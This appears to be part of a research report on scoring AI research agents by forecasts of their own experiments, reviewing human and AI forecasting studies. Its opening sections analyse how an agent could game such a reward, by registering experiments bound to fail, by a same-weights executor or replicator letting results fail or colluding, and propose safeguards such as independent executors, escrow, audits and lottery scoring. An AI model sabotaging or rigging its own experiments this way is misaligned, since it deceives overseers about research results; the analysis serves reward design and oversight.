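The agent still designs the experiment, so it can register one that is bound to fail. It might specify too little training for any method to work, and forecast a 0.02 probability of success. The executor will run the experiment as registered and produce a false null. Scoring the agent relative to a competent baseline forecaster removes the reward for this, because the baseline forecaster will read the registration and also forecast about 0.02.

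Separation makes research slower and less flexible. The executor has to rebuild the experiment from a written description, and the agent can't change course when something odd happens halfway through. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind proposal for markets in which AI agents trade ideas, data and laboratory time. It favours dividing the work between agents that propose ideas and laboratories that test them, but concedes that real science involves much more back-and-forth between the two.

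Shared model weights can undo the separation. If the executor is a copy of the forecasting model, it can probably guess the forecast from the registration. This does harm only if the executor is rewarded when the result matches the forecast, as it is when the developer trains both copies on the forecast score. Training then strengthens any behaviour in either copy that raises the score, as it would in a single agent. A phrase such as "quick test" in the registration could become a signal to let the experiment fail, even if nobody planned it. A safer executor is a different model that is rewarded for following the registration and never for the accuracy of the forecast.

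A cheaper check is to have a program rerun the registered code and data on a clean machine and compute the statistic. This catches invented numbers, discarded runs and files altered along the way, but it doubles the computing bill. It doesn't catch bugs, because they are still in the code when it is rerun. Chemistry experiments can't be checked this way because they don't run on a computer. Tomašev and colleagues discuss this as the "oracle problem", the difficulty of proving to a payment system that something happened in the physical world. They suggest instruments that sign their measurements cryptographically, with further monitoring in case someone feeds a sensor false inputs.

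### Replication before payment

Independent replication can also catch bugs, if the second team writes its own code. Tomašev and colleagues propose holding part of an agent's earnings from a finding in escrow. The market then offers an independent laboratory a bounty to repeat the experiment, and the agent receives the full amount only if the replication confirms the result. Training could similarly delay the reward until the replication is complete, which is feasible when an experiment takes an hour of computing but hardly feasible when it takes a season of crop trials.

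An escrow that requires two runs to give the same yes-or-no outcome would penalize honest work on noisy questions. If an experiment succeeds in 60% of runs, two honest runs agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the agent loses the held-back reward almost half the time. At a success rate of 98%, the runs agree 96% of the time, so the agent would again do best with predictable experiments. It would be fairer to check whether the two measured effects are compatible, given their margins of error, than whether they fall on the same side of the threshold.

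Tomašev and colleagues also want to pay laboratories for sharing null results, which a rival could invent to mislead competitors. They treat these false results separately. Anyone selling a null result would have to lock up a deposit proportional to its price, and would lose the deposit if an audit found the data false. They note that this favours institutions rich enough to leave money locked up.

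A replicator could also be corrupt, agreeing with the agent to confirm a false result and split the payment. Tomašev and colleagues would assign replicators at random, hide the agent's identity and the other replicators' work from them, and punish suspicious conduct with the loss of deposits and permissions. These measures make it hard for two strangers to collude, but two copies of one model may not need an agreement, because each can predict what the other would do. Even without collusion, they may make the same coding mistake, and the second null result will then look like independent confirmation of the first. A replication by a different model or a human team is considerably stronger evidence.

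### Audits and scoring by lottery

A laboratory that can't replicate every experiment can audit a random sample. A deliberately broken experiment is a distinct act that an auditor may find in the code, unlike the small exaggerations in Chan's model, so a large enough penalty can outweigh the gain. Suppose the auditor is about as accurate as the language model that Luo and colleagues gave the logs and code, catching 74% of sabotage and wrongly accusing 26% of honest agents. To cancel a gain of 0.36 by auditing one experiment in twenty, the penalty must be at least 0.36 ÷ (0.05 × (0.74 − 0.26)) = 15. An honest agent would then lose 0.05 × 0.26 × 15, or about 0.20 per experiment, to false accusations, while a real insight that moves a forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 earns only 0.04. The designer could refund the average loss, but occasional penalties of 15 would still obscure such small differences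 during training.

A random sample can be more useful as the source of the score itself. After the agent has fixed its forecasts, a lottery picks one experiment in ten. An independent executor runs the chosen experiments from their registrations, and the agent's reward is ten times its score on the executor's results. The other experiments earn nothing. An honest agent's expected reward is the same as if the executor had run every experiment. The results the agent reports from its own runs no longer affect its reward, so it gains nothing by faking or sabotaging them.

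The lottery makes the training signal noisier, because nine experiments in ten contribute nothing to it. The agent also loses any reward for doing its own runs well, so a developer who wants good experimental work has to reward that separately. The lottery also depends on the executor being independent of the agent. If the executor has the same weights and trains on the same score, the agent regains its influence over the one experiment in ten that counts.

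## How well scientists forecast experiments

Safeguards against cheating are worth adding only if an honest forecaster can predict experimental results more accurately than by always guessing the base rate. Most of the evidence on this comes from human scientists, and much of it concerns replications, in which one team repeats another team's published study with new data.

### Betting on replications

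In a replication market, researchers trade contracts on whether a published finding will hold up. Each contract pays one token if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the organisers exchange the tokens for money at the end. A trader who thinks a finding has a 0.7 chance of replicating will buy at any price below 0.7 tokens and sell at any price above it. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so the final price is a rough collective forecast.

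*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such markets, which covered 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. An automated market maker set the prices by Hanson's logarithmic rule, so participants traded under a proper scoring rule. They had 10 days to two weeks to trade, and could read the original paper and the replication plan. If a final price of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction of success, the prices were right for 75 findings (73%). The same people had answered a survey before trading, and their average answers were right for 68 findings (66%), a difference that could easily be due to luck.

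Counting correct classifications treats a forecast of 0.51 like one of 0.99. Gordon and colleagues also report the average gap between forecast and outcome, which was 0.384 for the markets and 0.423 for the surveys, and this difference is too large to put down to chance. They don't give Brier scores, but the means, standard deviations and correlations that they do give are enough to work them out:

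Brier score = (average forecast − frequency)² + variance of forecasts + variance of outcomes − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes.

This comes to about 0.19 for the markets and 0.21 for the surveys, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 0.5. So the forecasts were informative, but not much better than that baseline.

The traders were too optimistic. The average price was 0.63, but only 49% of the findings replicated. By the first term of the formula, this added only about 0.14², or 0.02, to the Brier score. The traders were also wrong more often when they predicted success. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 0.5 replicated, while about a third of the findings priced higher failed to replicate. Some of those failures may have been false negatives, because two of the four replication projects had limited statistical power.

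A much simpler forecast does nearly as well. The p-value of a result is the probability of getting one at least as strong by chance if there were no real effect. Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and the rest 28% of the time. Using just those two rates as forecasts would have given a Brier score of about 0.20. The comparison favours this rule because the rates come from the same findings it forecasts. Still, a baseline forecaster for research agents should use simple clues like this, or the relative score will reward an agent for noticing a p-value.

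A later market had weaker results. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, studied classic experiments on social behaviour and decision-making. The market and the survey each classified 64% correctly, with Brier scores of 0.22 for the market and 0.24 for the survey. Market prices implied that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. These figures are rough because there were only 28 studies, but they don't suggest that the earlier figures were too low.

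### SCORE

The largest test so far is SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA to find out whether people or machines could rate the credibility of thousands of published claims. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE's replication teams repeated studies from 164 papers, and 49% of the papers replicated. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

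Two groups collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers. Replication Markets ran surveys and markets like those above, while repliCATS had people discuss each claim in a structured group exercise and then combined their estimates mathematically. The Center for Open Science's announcement, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), gives success rates of 76% and 78% for the two methods, "by best performing metric".

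In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) report a median accuracy of 73% for Replication Markets, with a range of 68% to 76%, and 68% for repliCATS, with a range of 59% to 78%. The headline figures are the top of each range, and the best of several results usually overstates accuracy. The medians are fairer, and they match the results of the earlier markets. But the team could check the forecasts against only 37 replications, so the five points between the medians represent a difference of only two claims.

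The machine methods did worse. SCORE included three, one of which had software bots trade in an artificial market, and the Center for Open Science concludes that none was consistently effective. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems roughly reproduced the distribution of human judgements but could not distinguish replicable claims from the others. Their developers had designed them to predict human experts' judgements. A system with that target learns the experts' mistakes as well as their insights. A score based on actual outcomes would at least have penalised the mistakes.

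### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The prediction contest cited earlier as an example of modest resolution tested automated methods. The Center for Open Science opened it in 2025, and it ran for three rounds.

| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
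| 1 | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 46% | 8 | 32 points |

In the first round, every team would have done at least as well by predicting 0.5 every time. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63% in the second round, after the organisers released the first round's outcomes as training data. Seven of the second-round teams were new, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement. The table also shows only each team's best set of predictions, selected by Brier score after the outcomes were known.

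In the third round, the forecasts still distinguished fairly well between claims that replicated and claims that didn't. Of the top-rated fifth, 61% replicated, compared with 29% of the bottom-rated fifth. Calibration was worse, and the claims given the highest probabilities replicated much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had anchored on the earlier replication rates of 52% and 55%, when the new rate was 46%. The claims also came from a project on health behaviour, whereas those in the first two rounds came from SCORE.

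The change in base rate can explain only part of the decline. If a team's forecasts averaged 0.55 and 46% of the claims replicated, the mismatch would add 0.09², or about 0.008, to its Brier score. That would raise a score of 0.245 to just above 0.25, but it would not account for the relatively high scores that several teams received. With only 41 claims, the replication rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the drop from 55% to 46% may be due to chance.

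Even so, the episode is a warning for anyone who trains a forecaster on one set of experiments and uses it on another. The base rate for a research agent's experiments changes whenever the agent moves to a new topic or becomes more ambitious. Its forecasts may then lose their calibration but keep their resolution, and the designer will see this only after enough new results have come in.

Before the third round, the Center for Open Science said that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a workable way of evaluating research. By the estimate above, the human markets barely meet that standard.

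### Forecasting the size of an effect

Replication forecasts concern a yes-or-no outcome for a published study. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) tested forecasts of a new experiment instead. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to alternate between pressing the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, with a point for each pair. The experiment had 18 versions, called treatments, which motivated workers in different ways. Some paid by the point, some sent money to charity, and others relied on psychology, such as comparisons with other workers. About 550 people took part in each treatment, so the averages were precise.

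DellaVigna and Pope then showed academic experts the results of three treatments and asked them to forecast the average score in each of the other 15. Of the 314 experts they invited, 208 gave complete answers. The experiment was already over, but the two economists had arranged not to see the full results until they had collected the forecasts. A research assistant ran a script that monitored the data for them.

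The average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the actual results and missed by 94 points on average, about 5% of a typical score. Individual experts missed by an average of 169 points, and 96% of them did worse than the average forecast. Most experts beat the average forecast on some treatments, but the experts who did so usually differed from one treatment to the next, so their errors largely cancelled out. Averaging the forecasts of five experts reduced the error to 114 points, and averaging 20 reduced it to 99.

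Here, an agent should have to beat the error of the forecasters' average forecast, which is 94 points. If a designer made the mistake described earlier and used the forecasters' average error, the agent would only have to beat 169 points.

Expertise, as usually measured, did not improve forecasts. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and the least-cited third of the experts did best. Behavioural economists did no better than other economists or psychologists. Having written a paper on the topic of a treatment made no difference, and neither did having run studies on the same online platform. The experts had expected the most-cited among them to do better than the rest.

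Students and online workers had larger errors than the experts, mainly because they guessed too low for every treatment, but they ranked the treatments just as well. The average ranking by online workers correlated at 0.95 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.83 for the experts. A study of claims from early research on Covid-19, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), likewise found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and more experienced forecasters.

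Forecasters' track records predicted their accuracy better than their credentials did. One treatment paid 4 cents per 100 points, and the forecasters had already seen the results for 1 cent and 10 cents, so a careful forecaster could work out a good answer. Those who did well on this question also did better on the others, especially among the online workers. DellaVigna and Pope used performance on this question, together with signs of effort and confidence, to pick the most promising fifth of the online workers. Groups of 20 from this fifth had an average error of 81 points, compared with 101 for groups of 20 experts.

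These results come from one simple task, and most forecasters spent only about 20 minutes on the whole survey. Experts might have a larger advantage in a field where the details take years to learn. Still, the results support scoring each forecast individually, because reputation poorly predicted who would be right.

### Investigators forecasting their own trials

The forecasters discussed so far were predicting other people's experiments. In Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, the doctors and scientists in charge of trials (principal investigators) predicted their own, as a research agent does. Between 2013 and 2017, the team searched the American trial registry for new trials that had not yet started recruiting, and emailed the investigators within about six and a half months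 of registration.

The survey asked for the probability of three events:

- a statistically significant result in favour of the experimental treatment on the trial's primary outcome, the main thing it measures
- recruitment of the planned number of patients by the time the trial closed
- completion by the date in the original registration

Of 4,443 investigators, 740 (16.7%) replied. Benjamin and colleagues then waited until they had the primary outcomes of about 100 trials. By then, they could score many more of the forecasts about recruitment and timing.

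| Event | Trials scored | Average forecast | How often it occurred | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive primary outcome | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Recruitment target met | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Completed on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

On the scientific question, the investigators scored no better than a constant forecast of 50%. The 95% confidence interval for their score is 0.20 to 0.30, so they may have been as good as the replication markets or considerably worse than the 50% forecast. On recruitment and timing, they were clearly worse than the 50% forecast. Always forecasting the usual rate for such trials would have scored 0.26 for recruitment and 0.14 for timing.

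The investigators knew something about their treatments, despite the score of 0.25. In a random pair of trials, one with a positive outcome and one without, the positive one had the higher forecast about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The SCORE forecasters did about as well, scoring 0.76 on the same measure. The investigators lost this advantage over guessing through overconfidence. Twenty-three of the 104 put the chance of success at 90% or more. Designers commonly give a trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect they hope for, and Benjamin and colleagues point out that an investigator who understood such a design should rarely go above 80%.

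These results should be read with caution. Five in six investigators did not reply, although those who did resembled a sample of those who did not. Most of the 740 trials had no known primary outcome when the study ended. The team suspects that the trials with known outcomes were more often positive than the rest, which would make the investigators look more realistic than they are. Each person gave only one forecast per event, so the scores describe the group rather than any individual.

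The investigators also received no payment for accuracy. Nearly all of their answers were multiples of five, which may mean that they gave the survey little thought. Some may have felt that the leader of a trial should sound confident. Others may have felt that an ethical trial requires an answer of 50%, which was the most common forecast for the primary outcome. The study therefore measures forecasts that investigators made with no incentive to be accurate, and a proper score is meant to provide that incentive.

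### What carries over to a rewarded agent

The market results apply best to an agent that has no control over its experiment. Chandrashekar and colleagues barred anyone involved in running the replications from taking part, and turned away one applicant for that reason. Giving a research agent's experiments to a separate executor serves the same purpose.

The clinical investigators did have some control, mostly over recruitment and deadlines, but they predicted those worst. Control over an experiment evidently isn't enough to make forecasts accurate. But nobody rewarded the investigators when results matched their forecasts, so we can learn little from their record about how often a rewarded agent would steer its experiments toward the results it predicted.

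The definition of success affects all of these figures. Most of the replication projects required an effect in the original direction with a p-value below 0.05, but one of the four in the pooled analysis required a p-value below 0.0001. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions to the SCORE replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A forecaster who predicted 49% under the usual definition would be badly calibrated under either extreme. A registered event avoids this ambiguity, but accuracy in one set of experiments is still hard to compare with accuracy in another.

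There is little evidence that payment makes forecasts more accurate. In the four pooled markets, traders could earn money, but the surveys did not reward accuracy (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020, *Replication Markets*). The markets had smaller errors, but this could also be because traders saw each other's prices and had already thought about every study for the survey. DellaVigna and Pope tested the effect of payment more directly. They promised one group of online workers up to $5 each, depending on accuracy, while other workers had only a small chance of a prize of up to $100. The higher payment did not improve the forecasts.

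That result is only weak evidence against rewarding agents for calibrated predictions. Payment can make people try harder on one survey, but they can't learn from outcomes that arrive after it is over. Training with a reward scores an agent on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes and uses those scores to change the agent. None of these studies gave people that kind of practice.

A laboratory may also want to use forecasts to decide which experiments to run, but under ordinary scoring this gives the forecaster a reason to misreport. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tried a remedy with 162 researchers, who traded on 41 studies. The team announced in advance that it would replicate the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17.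 Without the random draw, traders would have had no reason to bet on studies in the middle. Bets on those studies paid more, in inverse proportion to their 2-in-17 chance of being drawn, which works out at 8.5 times as much.

The prices were still informative under this arrangement. Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the 12 with the lowest. A laboratory could use an agent's forecasts in the same way to choose which experiments to run, provided that every registered experiment still has some chance of being run.

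It isn't clear that the investigators were optimistic because the work was their own, though their optimism looks like the strongest reason to doubt that an agent can forecast its own work. They overestimated positive outcomes by 16 points, and the traders in the pooled markets overestimated other people's findings by 14. This is a loose comparison because the fields and questions differ. Benjamin and colleagues also mention an earlier study of neurology trials, in which people involved in a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts.

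Optimism is also the error that most plainly worsens a forecast score. Benjamin and colleagues report the miscalibration part of each Brier score. Subtracting it gives roughly the score the investigators would have had if someone had corrected their probabilities without changing how they ranked the trials.

| Event | Brier score | Miscalibration | Score after correction | Score for always giving the observed frequency |
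|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive primary outcome | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Recruitment target met | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Completed on time | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

This is a best case, because the forecasts are corrected using the same outcomes they are scored on. For the primary outcome, the corrected forecasts would do about as well as the replication markets, so the investigators' forecasts contained useful information despite their optimism. For recruitment and timing, nearly all of the improvement would come from learning that trials usually run late and often fall short of their targets. The investigators could hardly tell which trials would do so, and lowering their forecasts would not change that.

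## How well AI agents forecast their own experiments

AI agents can forecast the results of their own experiments better than a base rate. But in the study closest to the proposed procedure, they did no measurably better than a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the plans.

### Registered events on new papers

Kanke gave six language models seven papers on language processing, all released in August or September 2026, so that the models would find little follow-up work to copy. Each model read a paper and its code, searched the literature and registered five small experiments, each with a hypothesis, a statistic and a threshold. Once the registrations were final, the model estimated the probability of each registered event and ranked the five experiments by how much they were worth pursuing. Every model did this twice per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. In a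 team, two agents drafted experiments, another criticised the drafts, and a lead agent decided on the final five and made the forecasts. This produced 415 experiments.

The separate executors then had up to 45 minutes on a machine with one graphics processor to run each experiment. The clean rerun that decided each event agreed with the executor's own run in 403 of the 407 cases where both gave a value. Because a rerun repeats any bug in the code, three auditing models also checked the experiments and judged 369 of the 412 completed ones sound. When tested, the auditors flagged eight of ten experiments with planted defects and none of the ten originals.

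The agents received no reward for accurate forecasts. Their average Brier score was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a base-rate forecast that assigned each experiment the event rate from the other six papers. The last column of the table, calculated from the event rates, shows the Brier score from always forecasting the proposing model's own event rate.

| Proposing model | Event rate | Agent's Brier score | Fresh copy of the same model | Always forecasting that model's event rate |
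|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.160 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.210 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.206 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| Average | 37% | 0.192 | 0.198 | 0.218 |

Nearly half of the agents' advantage over the common base rate could come from knowing that some models' events occur less often than others'. Comparing each model's forecasts with its own event rate is a little unfair to the agents, because nobody knew those rates in advance. Even so, five of the six models beat their own rates, so they could tell to some extent which of their experiments would come out as registered. GPT-6 Luna did worse than its own rate.

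GPT-6 Astra had by far the best raw score, partly because the events it forecast seldom occurred. Claude Opus 5.5 had a much worse raw score, but it improved more on a constant forecast of its own event rate, by 0.051 compared with GPT-6 Astra's 0.040. On average, the two Claude models underestimated the probability of their events, and the other four models overestimated it.

### What the thresholds did

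Among sound experiments, events occurred 25% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and 52% of the time for the two Claude models. Event rates differ mainly because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required one end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, while the other models nearly always used the measured value. Suppose method A leads method B by 3 points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 5. The event "A leads by at least 2 points" has occurred, but "the lower end of the interval is at least 2 points" has not.

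An experiment can be informative even when its result misses the threshold the agent set. Reviewing models judged the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis. They judged it inconclusive in 20% of those that reached their threshold. Since 234 of the 369 sound experiments missed, the misses provided about 117 informative results and the hits at most 108. A bonus for reaching the threshold would therefore have given no reward for about half of the informative results. In the case where one agent set its threshold at 8 points and three others set theirs at 5, the reviewing models judged that all four results supported the hypothesis, including the one that missed.

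To measure the agents' preference for obvious experiments, Kanke asked each model to list ten follow-ups to each paper. The first experiment an agent wrote down was on one of these lists 61% of the time, and the fifth was on one 35% of the time. Agents ranked the experiment they had written first as the most worth pursuing in 47% of cases. The event occurred for 47% of the experiments that agents ranked first and 29% of those they ranked last.

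### How much an agent knows that a reader does not

To test whether designing an experiment helps an agent predict its results, Kanke had a fresh copy of each model make the same forecasts from the paper and the five registrations, without the agent's reasoning, literature search or code. The agents' average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.006 lower than the copies', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 lower to 0.009 higher. Three of the six models forecast their own experiments slightly better than their copies did, and the other three slightly worse.

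Other models sometimes predicted an experiment's results better than the model that designed it. On GPT-6 Luna's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.170 and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.251 (lower is better). Averaging the probabilities of all six models gave a score of 0.179, better than the agents' 0.192. Averaging also improved the human experts' forecasts in DellaVigna and Pope's study.

The study gave the agents little chance to acquire private knowledge. Every registration had to describe the experiment fully enough for a stranger to carry it out, as Kanke acknowledges, so most of what an agent knew about its experiment was in the text that the copy read. The agents could read code but not run it, so they could not do pilot studies. In the teams, the lead agent made the forecasts without having searched the literature or read the code itself. An agent halfway through a long project, with a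 record of failed runs and odd results, might know a good deal more than it had written in its registrations.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Earlier work asked models only to choose between two ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that a published paper had compared on the same benchmarks, and asked models which method had won on more of those benchmarks. Models without special training were right about half the time, though the scoring was slightly harsh because an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the pair was shown in the opposite order. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs, was right on 77% of 1,585 newer ones.

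On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, the fine-tuned system was right 64.4% of the time and the majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, a difference of seven pairs. The system also scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training. Wen and colleagues thus showed that a model can learn to predict research results from past ones, but a choice between two ideas does not reveal how confident the model is or how large a difference it expects.

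*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict numerical scores. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working programs for eight machine learning competitions. Half of the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, but all had to be changes that a competent researcher might suggest in good faith. Five models then predicted the new score from the program, its current score, the proposed change and the new code. The analysis covers the 269 changes that remained after the team removed failed runs and unusable predictions.

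Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). The weakest model, Kimi K3, was right about the direction 69% of the time and had an R² of 0.13. By the team's counts, roughly 43% of the changes improved the score, so always predicting no improvement would have been right about 57% of the time.

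Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average, a slope of 0.61. But any honest forecaster with incomplete information will appear to underestimate large effects by this measure, because it can't tell in advance which changes will be extreme. An ideal forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of only 0.49.

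For the scheme, the more useful measure is the slope of results on predictions, which shows how large the actual effect was, on average, when a model predicted a large one. This slope is R² divided by the slope of predictions on results, which gives 0.49/0.61 = 0.80 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 0.6 for Kimi K3. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain was therefore about 0.8 standard deviations on average. The large effects that the models predicted were somewhat too large, even though the models underestimated the largest effects that occurred. An agent that set its thresholds by its own predictions would miss them more often than it expected.

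Forecast accuracy varied widely between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. A good average record is therefore only weak evidence that an agent will forecast well on a new kind of problem.

The team also tested whether models are more optimistic about their own ideas. A model's predictions for its own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than the other models' predictions for the same ideas (interval −0.06 to 0.08). This is good evidence that models do not favor their own ideas, at least when they are shown them in a new conversation. The comparison does not test whether a model predicts the effects of its own ideas more accurately than other models do, and every predicting model could read the finished code.

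### Predicting one's own success

Coding agents have a much worse record. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software problems and asked for the probability that each solution would work. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the problems. A separate agent running the same model read each finished solution and, on average, gave it a 77% chance of being correct. Forecasts made before any solution was attempted averaged 99%. Always forecasting 99% would have given a Brier score of about 0.76, compared with 0.17 for always forecasting 22%.

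The other models were also overconfident. GPT-5.2 Codex gave its finished solutions a 73% chance of being correct but solved 35% of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave its solutions 61% and solved 27%. Their forecasts did little to separate successes from failures. A solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one 62% to 64% of the time before the attempt and 55% to 58% of the time afterwards, compared with 76% for the clinical investigators' forecasts of their trial results. Reviewing a plausible-looking solution seems to have raised the agent's confidence more than it helped the agent judge whether the solution was correct, although the sample was too small to establish the difference between forecasts made before and after the attempt.

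The age of the models may explain some of the contrast with the studies by Kanke and by Bansal and colleagues, who tested models released several months later. The tasks also differ in at least two ways:

- **What counts as failure.** A coding agent fails if any essential part of its solution is wrong, so it has to predict its own mistakes. Bansal and colleagues removed failed runs, and Kanke's agents handed their experiments to executors that completed nearly all of them.
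- **What the forecaster is judging.** The coding agents judged whether a solution was correct, which invites approval. The competition changes included many that their authors expected to do harm, and a registered event can fail to occur even when everyone has done good work.

A research agent that runs its own experiments has to predict both the effect and its own mistakes. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) studied agents that wrote programs to find patterns in DNA and, before each test, registered a range for the score their program would get. Across five versions of the system, the score fell inside the range only 32% to 61% of the time, and in four of the versions, most of the misses were below the range. The agents did not say how certain they were of each range, so there is no exact rate to compare these figures with, but the agents were plainly too optimistic.

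The agents, which used GLM-4.7, did not get better at predicting during a run either, although they could read their earlier predictions and results. A version of the system that made no predictions scored at least as well on the task. The study did not train the agents on their predictions, so it cannot settle whether a forecast reward would improve them. Smith doubts that scoring the predictions would help, and warns that it would give the agents a second target that might not track the quality of their work.

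Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. Each agent built a forecasting model and judged whether the model would beat the historical average on later data. When the returns contained no signal, the agents still expected to beat the average in 16% to 44% of the samples. A conventional statistical test found a signal in 8% of the same samples.

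Each agent also recorded a conclusion before it looked at the data. Comparing these conclusions with the final verdicts could have shown whether agents tend to find what they expect, but the article does not report that comparison. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu added one sentence about earlier research to the instructions and left the data unchanged. Changing that sentence from discouraging to encouraging raised the share of positive verdicts from 32% to 61% for Claude Opus 5.5, from 19% to 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 34% to 87% for GPT-6.1 Terra. What an agent is told to expect can therefore influence how it reads the data, even when no reward depends on the answer.

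The agents' probabilities were also too high. When these three agents concluded that their model would beat the average, they gave it a 59% to 69% chance, but it did so 35% to 48% of the time. The probabilities gave almost no information about which models would succeed beyond the yes-or-no verdicts.

### Past results, fields and question formats

Records of earlier experiments improve forecasts more than almost anything else researchers have tried. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 results from nine settings, including training small language models and tuning the software that runs them. They asked a model to predict the gain from changes it had not seen, then scored how well its ranking matched the true one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Earlier results from the same setting raised the average score across five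 settings from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, results from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

In one of these settings, agreement across 13 models ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without. More reasoning raised one model's agreement only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest reasoning level raised it to 0.89.

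*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit when models saw the first fifth of a training run and predicted the rest. Adding related runs reduced the error by 39% on one common type of curve. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. The models predicted a research agent's own progress over time no better than repeating its last score would, perhaps because future progress depends on experiments the agent has not yet chosen.

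Models can predict an experiment's score more accurately than by repeating the last score if they are told what the experiment is. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments and scores from the same project, and asked for the new score. They used 1,173 experiments from four machine learning tasks. Repeating the last score had an error of 0.61 on their measure. They reran some of the experiments with new random seeds and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The models' error was halfway between those two figures.

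That lower limit matters for choosing thresholds, because an agent that doesn't know how much a result varies by chance can't estimate how likely the result is to pass a threshold. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the strongest human researchers measured this variation in their first experiment, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

Most of these results come from machine learning, where models have read a lot about similar experiments. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. Accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions, lower on written answers and lowest on numerical ones. The low scores therefore partly reflect the question format, and they can't be compared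 directly with the 82% for predicting direction in machine learning.

The more serious problem for a forecast reward is that the models' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. The models were right about 20% of the time whether or not they rated an outcome as predictable, whereas the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they rated outcomes more predictable. A forecaster like this has no resolution, so correcting its probabilities could at best make it as accurate as always forecasting the base rate. The models that Sehwag and colleagues highlight, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than the ones Kanke tested, and newer models may do better in these fields.

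Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but background the models wrote themselves often lowered it. Kanke's agents also gained nothing measurable from their own reading. If both results hold more widely, doing more research before forecasting may not give an agent an advantage over a baseline forecaster.

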